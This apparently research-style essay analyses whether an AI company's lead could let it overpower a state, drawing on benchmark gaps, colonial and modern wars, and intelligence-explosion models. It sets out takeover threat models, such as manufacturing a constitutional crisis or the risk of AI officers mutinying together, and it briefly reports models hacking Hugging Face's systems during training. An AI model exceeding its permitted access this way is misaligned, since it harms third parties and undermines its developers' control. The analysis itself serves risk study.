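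Even on a single index, the length of a lead in months depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI finds a four-month gap between open and closed models, counting an open model as having caught up once it is no longer significantly worse than an older closed one. The gap would be six months if the open model had to score higher. The four-month gap corresponds to 8 points on the index, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, models that OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

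Most of these figures also measure the lead backward, as the time since the leader was where the follower is now. A clock-time lead is the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's present position. The two are equal only if the leader and follower move at the same pace. scaling01 calculated both for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that scored well above anything available when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. Including Mythos Preview did not change the backward-looking gap for Kimi K3, because Kimi K3 was still level with much older American models. Looking forward, scaling01 projected from past trends that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview in late December, more than eight months after the announcement, with a range of about seven to eleven months. A company could therefore make a very large advance without immediately changing its published lead.

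Gaps in test scores can understate a lead. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that leads in AI last months, not years. He cites the American lead over China on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two answers, which fell from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so the gap in points will shrink as the leader approaches that limit, even if the follower remains just as many months behind. Epoch AI's estimate of the Chinese lag has never fallen below four months. That estimate is consistent with Abiri's general conclusion, and he acknowledges that the value of a short lead depends on what the leader can do with it.

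The true gap between open and closed models may be considerably larger than four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis published on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may optimise more heavily for public tests than developers of closed models do. Some of the difference may instead arise because people who run private tests often use open models hosted by outside companies, which may run the models less well.

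### The AI a state can use

None of these figures directly measures a company's lead over a state. Measuring that lead requires comparing the company's best model, released or not, with the best model the state can use against the company. A government may have a contract to use the company's model, but it can hardly count on that model in a conflict with the company. It would have to use a rival's model, an open model, or one of its own.

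The delay begins before a model is released, because the company has the model first. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Fable 5, which had a similar score, came out on 9 June, nine weeks after that announcement. OpenAI published results for its o3 model in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. These delays vary, and outsiders learn about them only if the company discloses them.

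If a state relied on open models, these delays would add to the four to seven months by which open models trail released closed ones. The company's best internal model would then be very roughly five to eleven months ahead of anything the state could run. A state that could buy from another frontier developer might be only two or three months behind, but it would still have to test the new model, approve it and connect it to its own systems. If that took six months, the state would be further behind the company than the company's commercial rivals were.

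This administrative delay does not automatically shrink when research speeds up. In the invented example, a six-month approval process puts the state 15 ideas behind at the old pace and 150 behind at the new one. The second gap is larger than the company's 90-idea lead over its closest rival. So a company could stay level with its competitors while its lead over the state, measured in ideas, grew tenfold.

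A state can shorten the delay by getting access to models before their release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes how partners in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme, used Mythos Preview to find and fix software vulnerabilities before the model was available to the public. A government could demand similar access from every developer in its territory, so that it could use one company's model if another company became a threat.

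The number of chips each side has also matters, because if two sides have equally good models, the one that can run ten times as many copies is stronger. Differences of that size already exist between companies. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A state with a model as good as the company's could still get far less work from its AI, and an index of model capability would not show the difference.

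## What history shows about technological leads in war

No great power has ever been 30 years ahead of all the others, so the effect of such a lead can't be observed directly. Kokotajlo estimated it by comparing powerful states with the world of a generation earlier. He borrowed the Elo system for rating chess players, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 90% of the time. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have been at least 400 points stronger than the entire world of 30 years earlier. He said he was not a historian but felt fairly confident.

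His estimate that an AI project might need a lead of only 0.3 to 3 years depends on this claim. If a 30-year lead was enough only against certain opponents, or only to win battles, the estimate has the same limits.

### Warships, aircraft and the Germany of 1939

Most of Kokotajlo's evidence is about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were obsolete a decade or so later. The British battleship Dreadnought later made its predecessors obsolete too. By "obsolete" he means roughly that one new ship could defeat the combined fleet of the old type. He thinks aircraft improved just as fast, so that in a dogfight with planes 30 years older, only running out of ammunition would stop the newer ones.

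Naval history shows that a new weapon can matter greatly in a battle, but also that rivals have obtained such weapons quickly. In March 1862, during the American Civil War, the Confederate ironclad Virginia destroyed two large wooden warships in an afternoon. The next morning it fought the Monitor, a Northern ironclad, to a draw. Britain launched the Dreadnought in 1906, and Germany launched its first comparable battleship two years later. Neither lead came close to 30 years. Even a ship that could sink many older ships also could not occupy an inland city.

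Kokotajlo's most ambitious comparison is a thought experiment in which all of Germany in 1939 travels back to 1910. He thinks it would have been about 400 points stronger than the entire world of that time. One reader objected that German forces would have conquered Europe as fast as their tanks could arrive, but would soon have run out of petrol and stopped working. The Germany of 1939 depended on foreign trade, and the Russia of 1910 could not have supplied the goods that the Soviet Union sold to Germany until 1941. According to this reader, Germany also lacked the reserves of fuel and munitions to finish conquering western Europe, and the industry of 1910 could not have made up the shortage.

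Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, or spent a year or two adapting its economy and then conquered the world. When the reader stood by the objection, Kokotajlo acknowledged that it might be right.

Much of the German army of 1939 marched on foot and moved its supplies with horses, and the world of 1910 could have fed both the soldiers and the horses. But the tanks and aircraft that gave the army its advantage needed fuel and spare parts, which would have been harder to get. Earlier armies could live off the land and use their enemies' weapons, but by the First World War guns and railways differed too much from country to country for captured supplies to help much. In 1940, Germany beat a France with modern weapons in six weeks, so it could probably have beaten the France of 1910 before its stocks ran low. A 30-year lead may therefore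 have been enough to defeat one great power but not all of them.

### Omdurman

Kokotajlo also points to colonial wars, in which small, technologically advanced countries regularly beat much larger empires. He thinks any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted.

The Battle of Omdurman in Sudan is one of the strongest examples of a technological lead deciding a battle. On 2 September 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army of about 25,000 under Herbert Kitchener met about 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state, an Islamic state that had ruled most of Sudan since 1885. Kitchener had magazine rifles, machine guns, modern artillery and gunboats on the Nile. His army killed roughly 10,000 people that day and lost about 50, and the Mahdist state collapsed.

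The weapons explain the difference in losses, but modern weapons had failed in Sudan before. In 1883 the Mahdists destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 under a British officer, William Hicks. Hicks's army also had modern rifles, artillery and machine guns, but its soldiers were poorly trained, unwilling to be there and short of water. Kitchener advanced over more than two years and built a railway across the desert to supply his army. About two thirds of his soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese.

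### Allies and disease in the Spanish conquests

The Spanish conquests in the Americas involved much smaller forces. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later he took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men.

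The Spanish had horses, steel and gunpowder, which the Aztecs and Incas lacked, but 600 Spaniards could not have besieged a city the size of Tenochtitlan alone. Most of the besiegers were the Aztecs' local enemies, above all the Tlaxcalans, who contributed tens of thousands of soldiers. Smallpox also killed thousands of people in the city and badly weakened its army. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* credits the epidemic as much as Spanish military resources and strategy for the city's fall. In Peru, Pizarro arrived just as the Incas were ending a civil war.

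People who use these conquests to think about AI disagree about how much disease contributed to them. In one online debate, a participant argued that smallpox and other diseases had destroyed American societies before the Spaniards fought them, because a society that loses nine tenths of its people loses its chain of command and can no longer act as a state. The reply was that Portugal seized important ports around the Indian Ocean at about the same time, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and without such help from disease. Most of the population loss in Mexico also came after the conquest. Disease probably made the Spanish victories much easier, but it does not explain why such small forces could exploit the disorder.

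Technology doesn't fully explain the Spanish conquest of Mexico either. If Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. The Spaniards also had experience of conquest, from the Caribbean and elsewhere, while their opponents had never dealt with anyone like them. Cortés and his men were also good at judging whom to threaten and whom to recruit.

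These expeditions were also largely private. The historian Henry Kamen, quoted in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020), says Spain used no army for the conquest. Adventurers armed and financed themselves under licence from the Crown, which later tried to bring them under its control.

The political scientist J. C. Sharman thinks much the same is true of European expansion in general before the Industrial Revolution. European states fought each other with massed musketeers and ever larger armies, but they almost never fought that way overseas. Sharman's *Myths of military revolution* attributes European success mainly to local allies and to deference towards powerful non-Western states. According to a New York Journal of Books review of his book *Empires of the Weak*, he also argues that Europeans dominated the seas largely by default,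 because the great land powers of Asia and Africa took little interest in fighting or trading there.

Sharman's argument weakens Kokotajlo's claim for the early part of the 300 years it covers, but not for the period when technology changed fastest. Phillips and Sharman think Europeans mostly lacked the military superiority to impose their will on other continents until the middle or late 19th century. The claim is most plausible for roughly the century after 1850, which includes Omdurman and most of Kokotajlo's examples of warships and aircraft.

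### Skill in the Gulf War

In 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) reports that 795,000 coalition troops defeated an army of hundreds of thousands and lost only 240 attackers, fewer than one in 3,000. Israel had lost soldiers at more than ten times that rate in the 1967 Six-Day War. Even the best published forecast of coalition casualties was too high by a factor of three.

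Stephen Biddle, a defence analyst, found that the details did not fit the usual explanation, which was better technology. The US Marines mostly used tanks from the 1960s, without the army's thermal sights, larger guns or newer armour, yet they lost fewer tanks than the army. At the army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with the newest American tanks had fought hundreds of mock battles and almost always lost to a skilled opposing force that simulated the Soviet-designed T-72, one of Iraq's tanks.

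Some Iraqi forces did fight. In the battle of 73 Easting, an elite Iraqi brigade stayed at its weapons, and Iraqi forces later counterattacked. Three American cavalry troops still destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost only one to Iraqi fire. The Iraqis had made two serious mistakes. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which gave away their positions and did not stop shells, and their outposts had failed to warn them that the Americans were coming.

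Researchers rebuilt the battle in a computer simulation and fought it again under different conditions. The American force had 68 armoured vehicles.

| Change from the real battle | US vehicles lost in the simulation |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly | 5 |
| Iraqis receive a warning | about 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and receive a warning | almost 50 |
| Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
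| Americans have no thermal sights, and Iraqis receive a warning | 39 |
| Americans have neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| Americans arrive in a strung-out formation | more than 25 |

The Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles, despite their technology, against a defence that made neither mistake, while Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. Thermal sights worked through the sandstorm that covered the battlefield, but they could not detect a tank below ground level. A properly dug-in tank crew could stay hidden until the Americans came close enough for both sides to see each other. But a defence that made just one of the two mistakes did almost as badly as the real Iraqi defence.

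Biddle concluded that advanced weapons make mistakes more damaging. The better the attacker's technology, the closer to perfect the defence has to be, though a skilled defender can cancel much of the advantage. The evidence comes from a simulation of a single battle in flat desert, and it concerns losses in an engagement, not the outcome of a war. But it fits the results from the training centre, and it explains how a moderate lead could have such large effects. The T-72 dated from the early 1970s and the newest American tank from the mid-1980s, less than 20 years later.

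Biddle's conclusion is reassuring for a state with a competent army, at least while humans do the planning on both sides. An AI that planned better than any human staff might find mistakes in a defence that human experts considered sound. The state could use its own AI to look for those mistakes, but it would need one good enough to find them before the attacker did.

### Losing with better weapons

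The coalition freed Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power in Iraq. In Afghanistan, the United States went further and removed the government. When it attacked in October 2001, most of the heavy weapons in the country dated from the Soviet war of the 1980s or earlier. One of Kokotajlo's readers therefore called the invasion a close approximation of a 30-year technological gap.

The Taliban government fell within about two months. American aircraft and small teams of special forces were essential, but Afghan militias did most of the fighting on the ground. The war then continued for almost 20 years. The United States had about 100,000 troops in the country at the peak of its deployment, and about 2,400 American service members died over the course of the war. More than 50,000 Taliban and other insurgents are thought to have died, yet the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021 while the Americans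 were still withdrawing.

The Taliban outlasted the United States in Afghanistan without ever coming close to American technology. They had refuges in Pakistan and fighters who accepted heavy losses, and many Afghan soldiers did not think their government was worth dying for. Because the Taliban lived in Afghanistan, they also cared about the outcome for longer than the Americans did.

This outcome does not refute Kokotajlo's claim that a state 30 years ahead could win a war against everyone else, because the United States could have used far more force than it did. But a government that wants a functioning country at the end cannot use all the force it has, and a company that wanted to govern would have the same problem. European empires had trouble lasting too. In *Empires of the Weak*, another review of Sharman's book, Gordon notes that Sharman contrasts the Qing, Mughal and Ottoman land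 empires, which lasted centuries, with Europe's maritime empires, which often lasted only decades, especially under direct state control.

For a company that wanted only immunity, the Taliban might be a more useful example than the Americans. Such a company could succeed without defeating the state if it made enforcement so burdensome that the government gave up. But unlike guerrillas, its data centres could not scatter into villages and mountains.

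### The East India Company

A private company has overpowered states before. The English East India Company, which Queen Elizabeth I chartered in 1600 to trade with Asia, eventually ruled most of India. *The Company-State* (Stern, 2011) quotes the politician Thomas Babington Macaulay, who in 1833 found it "strange, very strange" that a "joint stock society of traders" should rule more people, collect more net revenue and command a larger army than the British government did directly.

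Phillips and Sharman call such organisations company-states. They had shareholders and directors and existed to make a profit, but their charters also let them wage war, sign treaties with non-European rulers, collect taxes, mint money and try criminals. Phillips and Sharman's book *Outsourcing Empire*, as quoted in the journal Connections, calls them "syncretic Frankenstein monsters". European rulers granted these powers because they could not afford overseas expansion themselves. Investors' money stayed in the company after each voyage, so the company could survive failures that would have ruined a group of merchants.

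For its first century and a half, the East India Company did not overpower any major Indian state. The Mughal emperor ruled more than 100 million people and commanded hundreds of thousands of cavalry, so the Company asked him for trading privileges. As the Mughal Empire weakened in the 18th century, its provinces became largely independent and competed with each other and with newer states. The Company then had weaker opponents and could choose among allies.

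At Plassey in Bengal in 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 East India Company soldiers, most of them Indian, against an army of perhaps 50,000. He had already made a deal with Mir Jafar, one of the opposing commanders, who kept his troops out of the battle and became ruler of Bengal in return. The Company lost fewer than 100 men. After it won a harder battle at Buxar in 1764, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

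Those taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more territory. By 1805 the Company had more than 150,000 troops, the vast majority of them Indian. It had also borrowed heavily from Indian bankers. India thus supplied much of the money and most of the soldiers for its own conquest. The Company kept calling itself the emperor's loyal vassal long after he had lost any real power over it.

Sharman's case against technological explanations is weaker for this later period. European-style infantry and artillery gave the Company real advantages, although Indian rulers adopted many of the same methods. By the 1790s the Company also had more revenue than any other power in India. British control of the sea helped it in its wars with Mysore, a southern state whose rulers had tried to build their own navy. Military technology, money and local support reinforced one another, and it is hard to say how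 far the Company would have got with only one of them.

The Company had more trouble controlling its own people. Letters between London and India took months, so its agents made many important decisions themselves. To keep them loyal, the directors let employees trade on their own account and buy shares. Still, in 1809 more than 90% of the white officers in the Company's southern territories joined a mutiny against their governor. In 1857 Indian regiments in the north started a rebellion that ended Company rule.

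The British state had been taking control of the Company long before that. In 1772 the Company ran short of money and asked the government for a loan. Parliament granted it, but the following year passed a law regulating how the Company governed. A second law in 1784 put its political decisions under a government board. Parliament also impeached Warren Hastings, the Company's first governor-general, though it eventually acquitted him. The Company lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833. After the rebellion, the Crown took over its army and territory.

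Phillips and Sharman attribute this decline to the cost of conquest and the growing strength of European states. The Company spent so much on its wars that it lost its commercial independence, and scandals such as the Bengal famine gave the government reasons to intervene. Meanwhile, states learned to govern distant territories through their own professional officials. Similarly, the Dutch East India Company ruled more people in the late 18th century than lived in the Netherlands, but governing them cost more than its trade brought in, and by 1800 it was bankrupt.

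The East India Company had a large army and never used it against Britain. The army was in India, while the company's directors, shareholders and headquarters were in London. Its British officers would have had to fight their own country, and the company's legal right to exist depended on a charter that Parliament could change. Men who had made fortunes in India bought seats in Parliament, which gave the company political influence, but this only slowed its loss of independence.

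A frontier AI developer's position towards its home state is similar to the East India Company's towards Britain. The Company is therefore a better precedent for an AI company overpowering a weak foreign state than for one overpowering the United States. The Company also needed many decades and a licence to use force. A developer with vastly superhuman AI might need much less time, but no government has given an AI developer a comparable licence.

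### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, when it was also the richest country in the world and had just won a war. If a lead in one decisive technology were enough for conquest, this should have been the best opportunity in modern history. Some senior officers joined calls for a preventive war, but according to Pimpale, the idea never went beyond a strategy exercise.

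Moral and political objections aside, the United States had only about nine atomic bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. It had sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet Union still had a large army in central Europe. A nuclear attack might not have stopped that army, and the Americans would then have had to occupy the largest country in the world.

The United States could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union even while it alone had the atomic bomb. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin, and the United States and its allies flew in food and coal for almost a year. The bomb did not prevent the blockade, though it may have deterred the Soviet Union from going further.

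American leaders also did not know how long their lead would last. US intelligence thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. A leader who expects another four years has less reason to take an enormous risk immediately. An AI company could likewise overestimate its lead over a rival that works in secret, or underestimate its lead and act too early.

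The United States kept its advantage for a time after its monopoly ended. Pimpale extends the period in which a preventive war was conceivable into the mid-1950s, because the Soviet Union at first had few practical means of delivering a bomb to the United States. President Eisenhower raised his objection about the lack of bulldozers in those later years, when the United States had far more bombs. A shortage of weapons no longer explained American restraint by then, so the expected death toll and the difficulty of governing afterward must have mattered more.

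### What AI might supply

These cases do not support 30 years, or any other number, as the lead that wins a war. A much shorter lead produced an extremely one-sided victory in 1991 because the Iraqis made mistakes, and a lead of perhaps 30 years ended in defeat in Afghanistan. The lead needed depends on how competent and united the opponent is, and on whether the attacker wants to win a battle or govern a country. Converting 30 years into AI time therefore leaves out some of the most important variables.

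Of the things a company would lack, AI seems most likely to supply skill. Hicks and Kitchener had similar kinds of weapons, but Kitchener had better soldiers and a railway. An AI that was far better than human experts at planning, logistics and training could give a company much of the competence that armies take decades to acquire. It might also help the company understand its opponents better than they understood it, an advantage Cortés gained from experience.

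AI could also solve the problem the East India Company had controlling its agents. Copies of a model can communicate without waiting months for letters, and they do not need pay or private trade to stay loyal. Executives with obedient AI officers and administrators would have little to fear from a mutiny like the one in 1809. But if the AI systems had goals of their own, the problem would be worse than the East India Company's, because all the officers might mutiny at once.

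It is less clear whether AI could supply allies. The Tlaxcalans and Mir Jafar already wanted a change of ruler, and Cortés and Clive only had to get them to trust that they would benefit from it. A company with superhuman AI might be very good at finding such people and would have a great deal of money and technology to offer them. But it would find fewer people willing to use force in a united country with a legitimate government. Its prospects would probably be better during a constitutional crisis, when officials and soldiers already disagreed about whom to obey, and it might try to cause one if its AI were persuasive enough.

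Better planning alone would not give an AI company fuel, finished weapons or people willing to live under its rule. The Americans knew how to build an atomic bomb in 1945 but still had only a handful a year later. The company would need some way to turn its knowledge into physical force. It would also start within reach of the state's police, whereas the East India Company's army was an ocean away from London.

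## How a small lead could become a large one

In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other on Chatbot Arena. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives Anthropic 1,503 points and OpenAI 1,481. On the site's Elo-style scale, that 22-point gap means users would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. Nobody could overpower a state with that advantage, but a lead this small might become very large if AI systems took over AI research.

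### Faster research, same few months

AI researchers think of a change to a model or its training, write the code, run an experiment and decide from the results what to try next. If AI systems become good enough to do all of this, a company can put many thousands of copies to work on its next model. That model is better at research, so the one after it takes less time. If this continues, each month brings more progress than the last, and a company that started a few months before its rivals gets further ahead in capability even if they stay only a few months behind. The distance between Kokotajlo's two accelerating cars grows in the same way.

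Ajeya Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that there is a good chance that a company that leads by a few months around "AI research parity" (roughly when AI matches human researchers) will quickly develop superhuman AI vastly more powerful than its competitors' systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also warns that small differences in technical skill between companies could turn into large differences in capability.

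In Cotra's argument, the leader speeds up first. A rival speeds up only once it has equally good AI, and by then the leader has had several months at the higher speed. The argument therefore avoids Kokotajlo's mistake of assuming that a lead measured in years would survive if everyone sped up together.

Cotra stresses that the outcome depends on takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from matching human researchers to being far better than them. If takeoff lasted ten years at an even pace, a company with a three-month lead would never be ahead by more than a fortieth of that progress. If takeoff lasted three months, the company would finish by the time its rival started. She thinks takeoff speed also determines whether a company that kept its best AI to itself could quickly develop weapons that threatened the US military.

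### Why the threshold is one

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software, which makes AI progress accelerate even without more chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish it from explosions in which AI also improves chip technology or chip production. The software version matters most for a company's lead because the company could go through it with the data centres it already has, without new factories.

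Whether progress would accelerate depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. A discovery that doubles the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last one, twice as many researchers will finish it in the same time. If it takes less than twice as much, it will come sooner, and the one after that sooner still. If it takes more than twice as much, progress will slow even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

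The return to research is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The threshold is one, because at that value the growing number of AI researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty of the work. The table shows what happens above and below the threshold if the first doubling takes four months.

| Return to research | Time for the second doubling | Time for the first five doublings |
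| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 8 months | more than 10 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 3.6 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 2.8 months | 11 months |

These figures assume that twice as many researchers get twice as much done in the same time. The model also can't hold forever, because with a return of 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 14 months. At some point the return must fall or the software must reach the limit of what the chips can do.

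Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. The same seems to have been true of AI software while people did the research. The case for an explosion is that AI software can do the research on its own successor, so better software would automatically add to the research effort, which better technology in other industries did not do.

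### Estimates of the return

One way to estimate the return is to compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Cunningham and colleagues start from an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third every year. They assume that research effort also triples every year, because the leading companies' staff and experimental compute have both grown at about that rate. This gives a return of one, which is exactly the threshold.

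That result is much less precise than it looks. One estimate they cite is that pretraining, the first stage of training, improves 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models. Another is that the whole development process improves tenfold a year. If research effort tripled in both cases, the return would be about 0.8 under the first estimate, which implies that progress would fizzle out, and about 2.1 under the second, which implies an explosion.

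In April 2025 Forethought estimated a 40% chance that the first four months after AI research is fully automated would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates, a ninefold speedup. The longer paper on this model, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), gives about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten.

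These probabilities depend partly on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimated these limits by asking people how far AI could exceed the human brain's efficiency. When a reader criticised the estimate, one of the two authors accepted that the true uncertainty was much larger than in their simulations, and that they should have put more probability on really dramatic explosions.

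Forethought's 40% also applies only if full automation happens. METR put a different question to forecasters in August 2025, asking whether the growth of effective compute, which combines chips and software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, gave it 8%. Those estimates allow for the possibility that nobody automates AI research by then, and they predate most of the evidence from 2026.

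### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the work. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With a return of one, the acceleration would sustain itself if those 4.5 points doubled the amount of research a company does, which works out to roughly 15% more research per point. They put the actual increase at about 9% per point. Doubling efficiency would then increase research by only about half, so they conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough".

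The 9% comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think four times is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in a separate survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

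Their conclusion about the present therefore looks fairly safe, but it is a weaker guide to next year, because the 9% is an average over the whole period and they think the effect of each point is growing. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, called their calibration a very loose first draft and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

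Anthropic publishes its own measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude did at least large parts of the task under closer direction. It did none of the work fully autonomously. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built this prototype index from Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

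The share of work that AI leads rose very quickly, but research did not necessarily speed up as much. If that 26% used to take 26% of the researchers' time and now took none, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the rest. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe it was moving twice as fast.

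METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, for drawing conclusions from a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. In the same review, METR pointed out that AI research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. A lead could therefore start to grow while people still supervised every task.

OpenAI claimed in September that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction, while people still set the priorities. In an update on this work, OpenAI also mentioned pausing some training after its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). Such a pause gives rivals time to catch up, and pauses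 may become more common if AI systems do more of the research with less supervision.

AI's research skills are also uneven. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project. Claude models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This matters because many sceptics expect human judgement about what to try next to remain the bottleneck.

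### Experiments need chips

AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and a software intelligence explosion does not give them any more chips. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If a company has enough chips for 100 large experiments a month, a million AI researchers could choose those experiments very carefully but could not run more than 100.

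If good ideas can't replace experiments at all, adding researchers soon stops helping. Progress on a fixed number of chips would then accelerate only if better software made further improvements easier to find, and so far they seem to have become harder.

One reply is that better researchers learn more from each experiment. Another is that they can test an idea on a small model before trying it on a large one. A third is that as training becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments of a given size. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of researchers and compute, to try to estimate how well researchers can substitute for compute. Their results were inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

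Small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones if an improvement works only in large models. One study found that algorithms had improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a model's capability is its training compute multiplied by the smaller of its algorithm quality and its training compute. With 10 units of compute, capability could not exceed 100, however good the algorithms were. They do not claim that AI works this way, but the true relationship may be partly like this.

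If chips turn out to limit progress, a company would need a lead in chips as well as in software. A leader could use the revenue from its better models to buy more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues think this feedback is already happening within individual companies. But it is slower than the software loop, because somebody has to manufacture the chips and build the data centres. Investors also fund most of the companies' spending, and they can fund a rival too.

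### Returns diminish

AI will probably improve some parts of model development much faster than others. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI reduces the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. Training would still need about half as much compute as before, because the other step hasn't improved. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for this pattern, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI also improves the neglected step. Some steps also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast on that chip.

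Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that this kind of friction will build up, with more waste and repetition as companies add compute and agents. It also predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect, even though AI will be central to developing new models.

A large growth spurt might be enough for a company to overpower a state, even if the acceleration did not last forever. The spurt in the example would be too small. Software efficiency triples every year in the estimate above, so it already doubles about every eight months.

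The acceleration could also leave out abilities that matter for overpowering a state. AI systems learn most easily from tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code faster or proving a theorem. Cunningham and colleagues think these narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate soon than broad ones. A company might then be years ahead in designing algorithms but only months ahead in predicting how a general or a minister will react. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that narrow progress could also speed up broader capabilities, for example if AI discovered a training method that let models learn new skills from very few examples.

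### Work that cannot be divided

The calculations above assumed that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) doubts that this holds for very large numbers of AI researchers. Making the same discovery twice is no more useful than making it once, so additional researchers help only if they can do different useful work at the same time. He gives the example of a factory, where no number of today's engineers could double productivity in ten minutes because they would have to find changes, make them, test them and then start again.

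AI research has the same problem. Parts of a training run have to wait for earlier parts, and faster chips would shorten the wait, but adding more chips doesn't remove it. A million AI researchers would also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating each other's work. Trammell calls the tools and methods for doing this "parallelization technology". If this technology improves as fast as the research effort grows, coordination does not slow the explosion. If it improves more slowly, the explosion takes longer, or research settles at a higher but steady speed.

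Trammell does not think such limits will necessarily prevent or even delay an explosion. Copies of a model can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and results, so switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together usefully. AI researchers might also become more intelligent. However, copies of one model tend to have the same biases, which makes a thousand of them less useful than a thousand different people. Hardly anyone has studied when additional AI agents stop helping, and Trammell suggests testing this by giving growing numbers of them the same research problem for a fixed period.

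These limits can slow the growth of a company's lead, but they also make it harder for a rival to close the gap. A company with ten times as many AI researchers as its rival may progress much less than ten times as fast. But a rival that falls behind cannot catch up just by adding researchers, because it also has to wait for its experiments and training runs. Its main way to save time is to learn from the leader which experiments are worth running.

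### Rivals learn what the leader knows

Discoveries have leaked quickly between AI companies so far. If most of the leader's discoveries reached its rivals within weeks, its lead would stay small no matter how fast research became.

Automation would probably make leaks rarer, because fewer people would need to understand the work and, as Trammell points out, AI models will presumably not leave to start a competitor.

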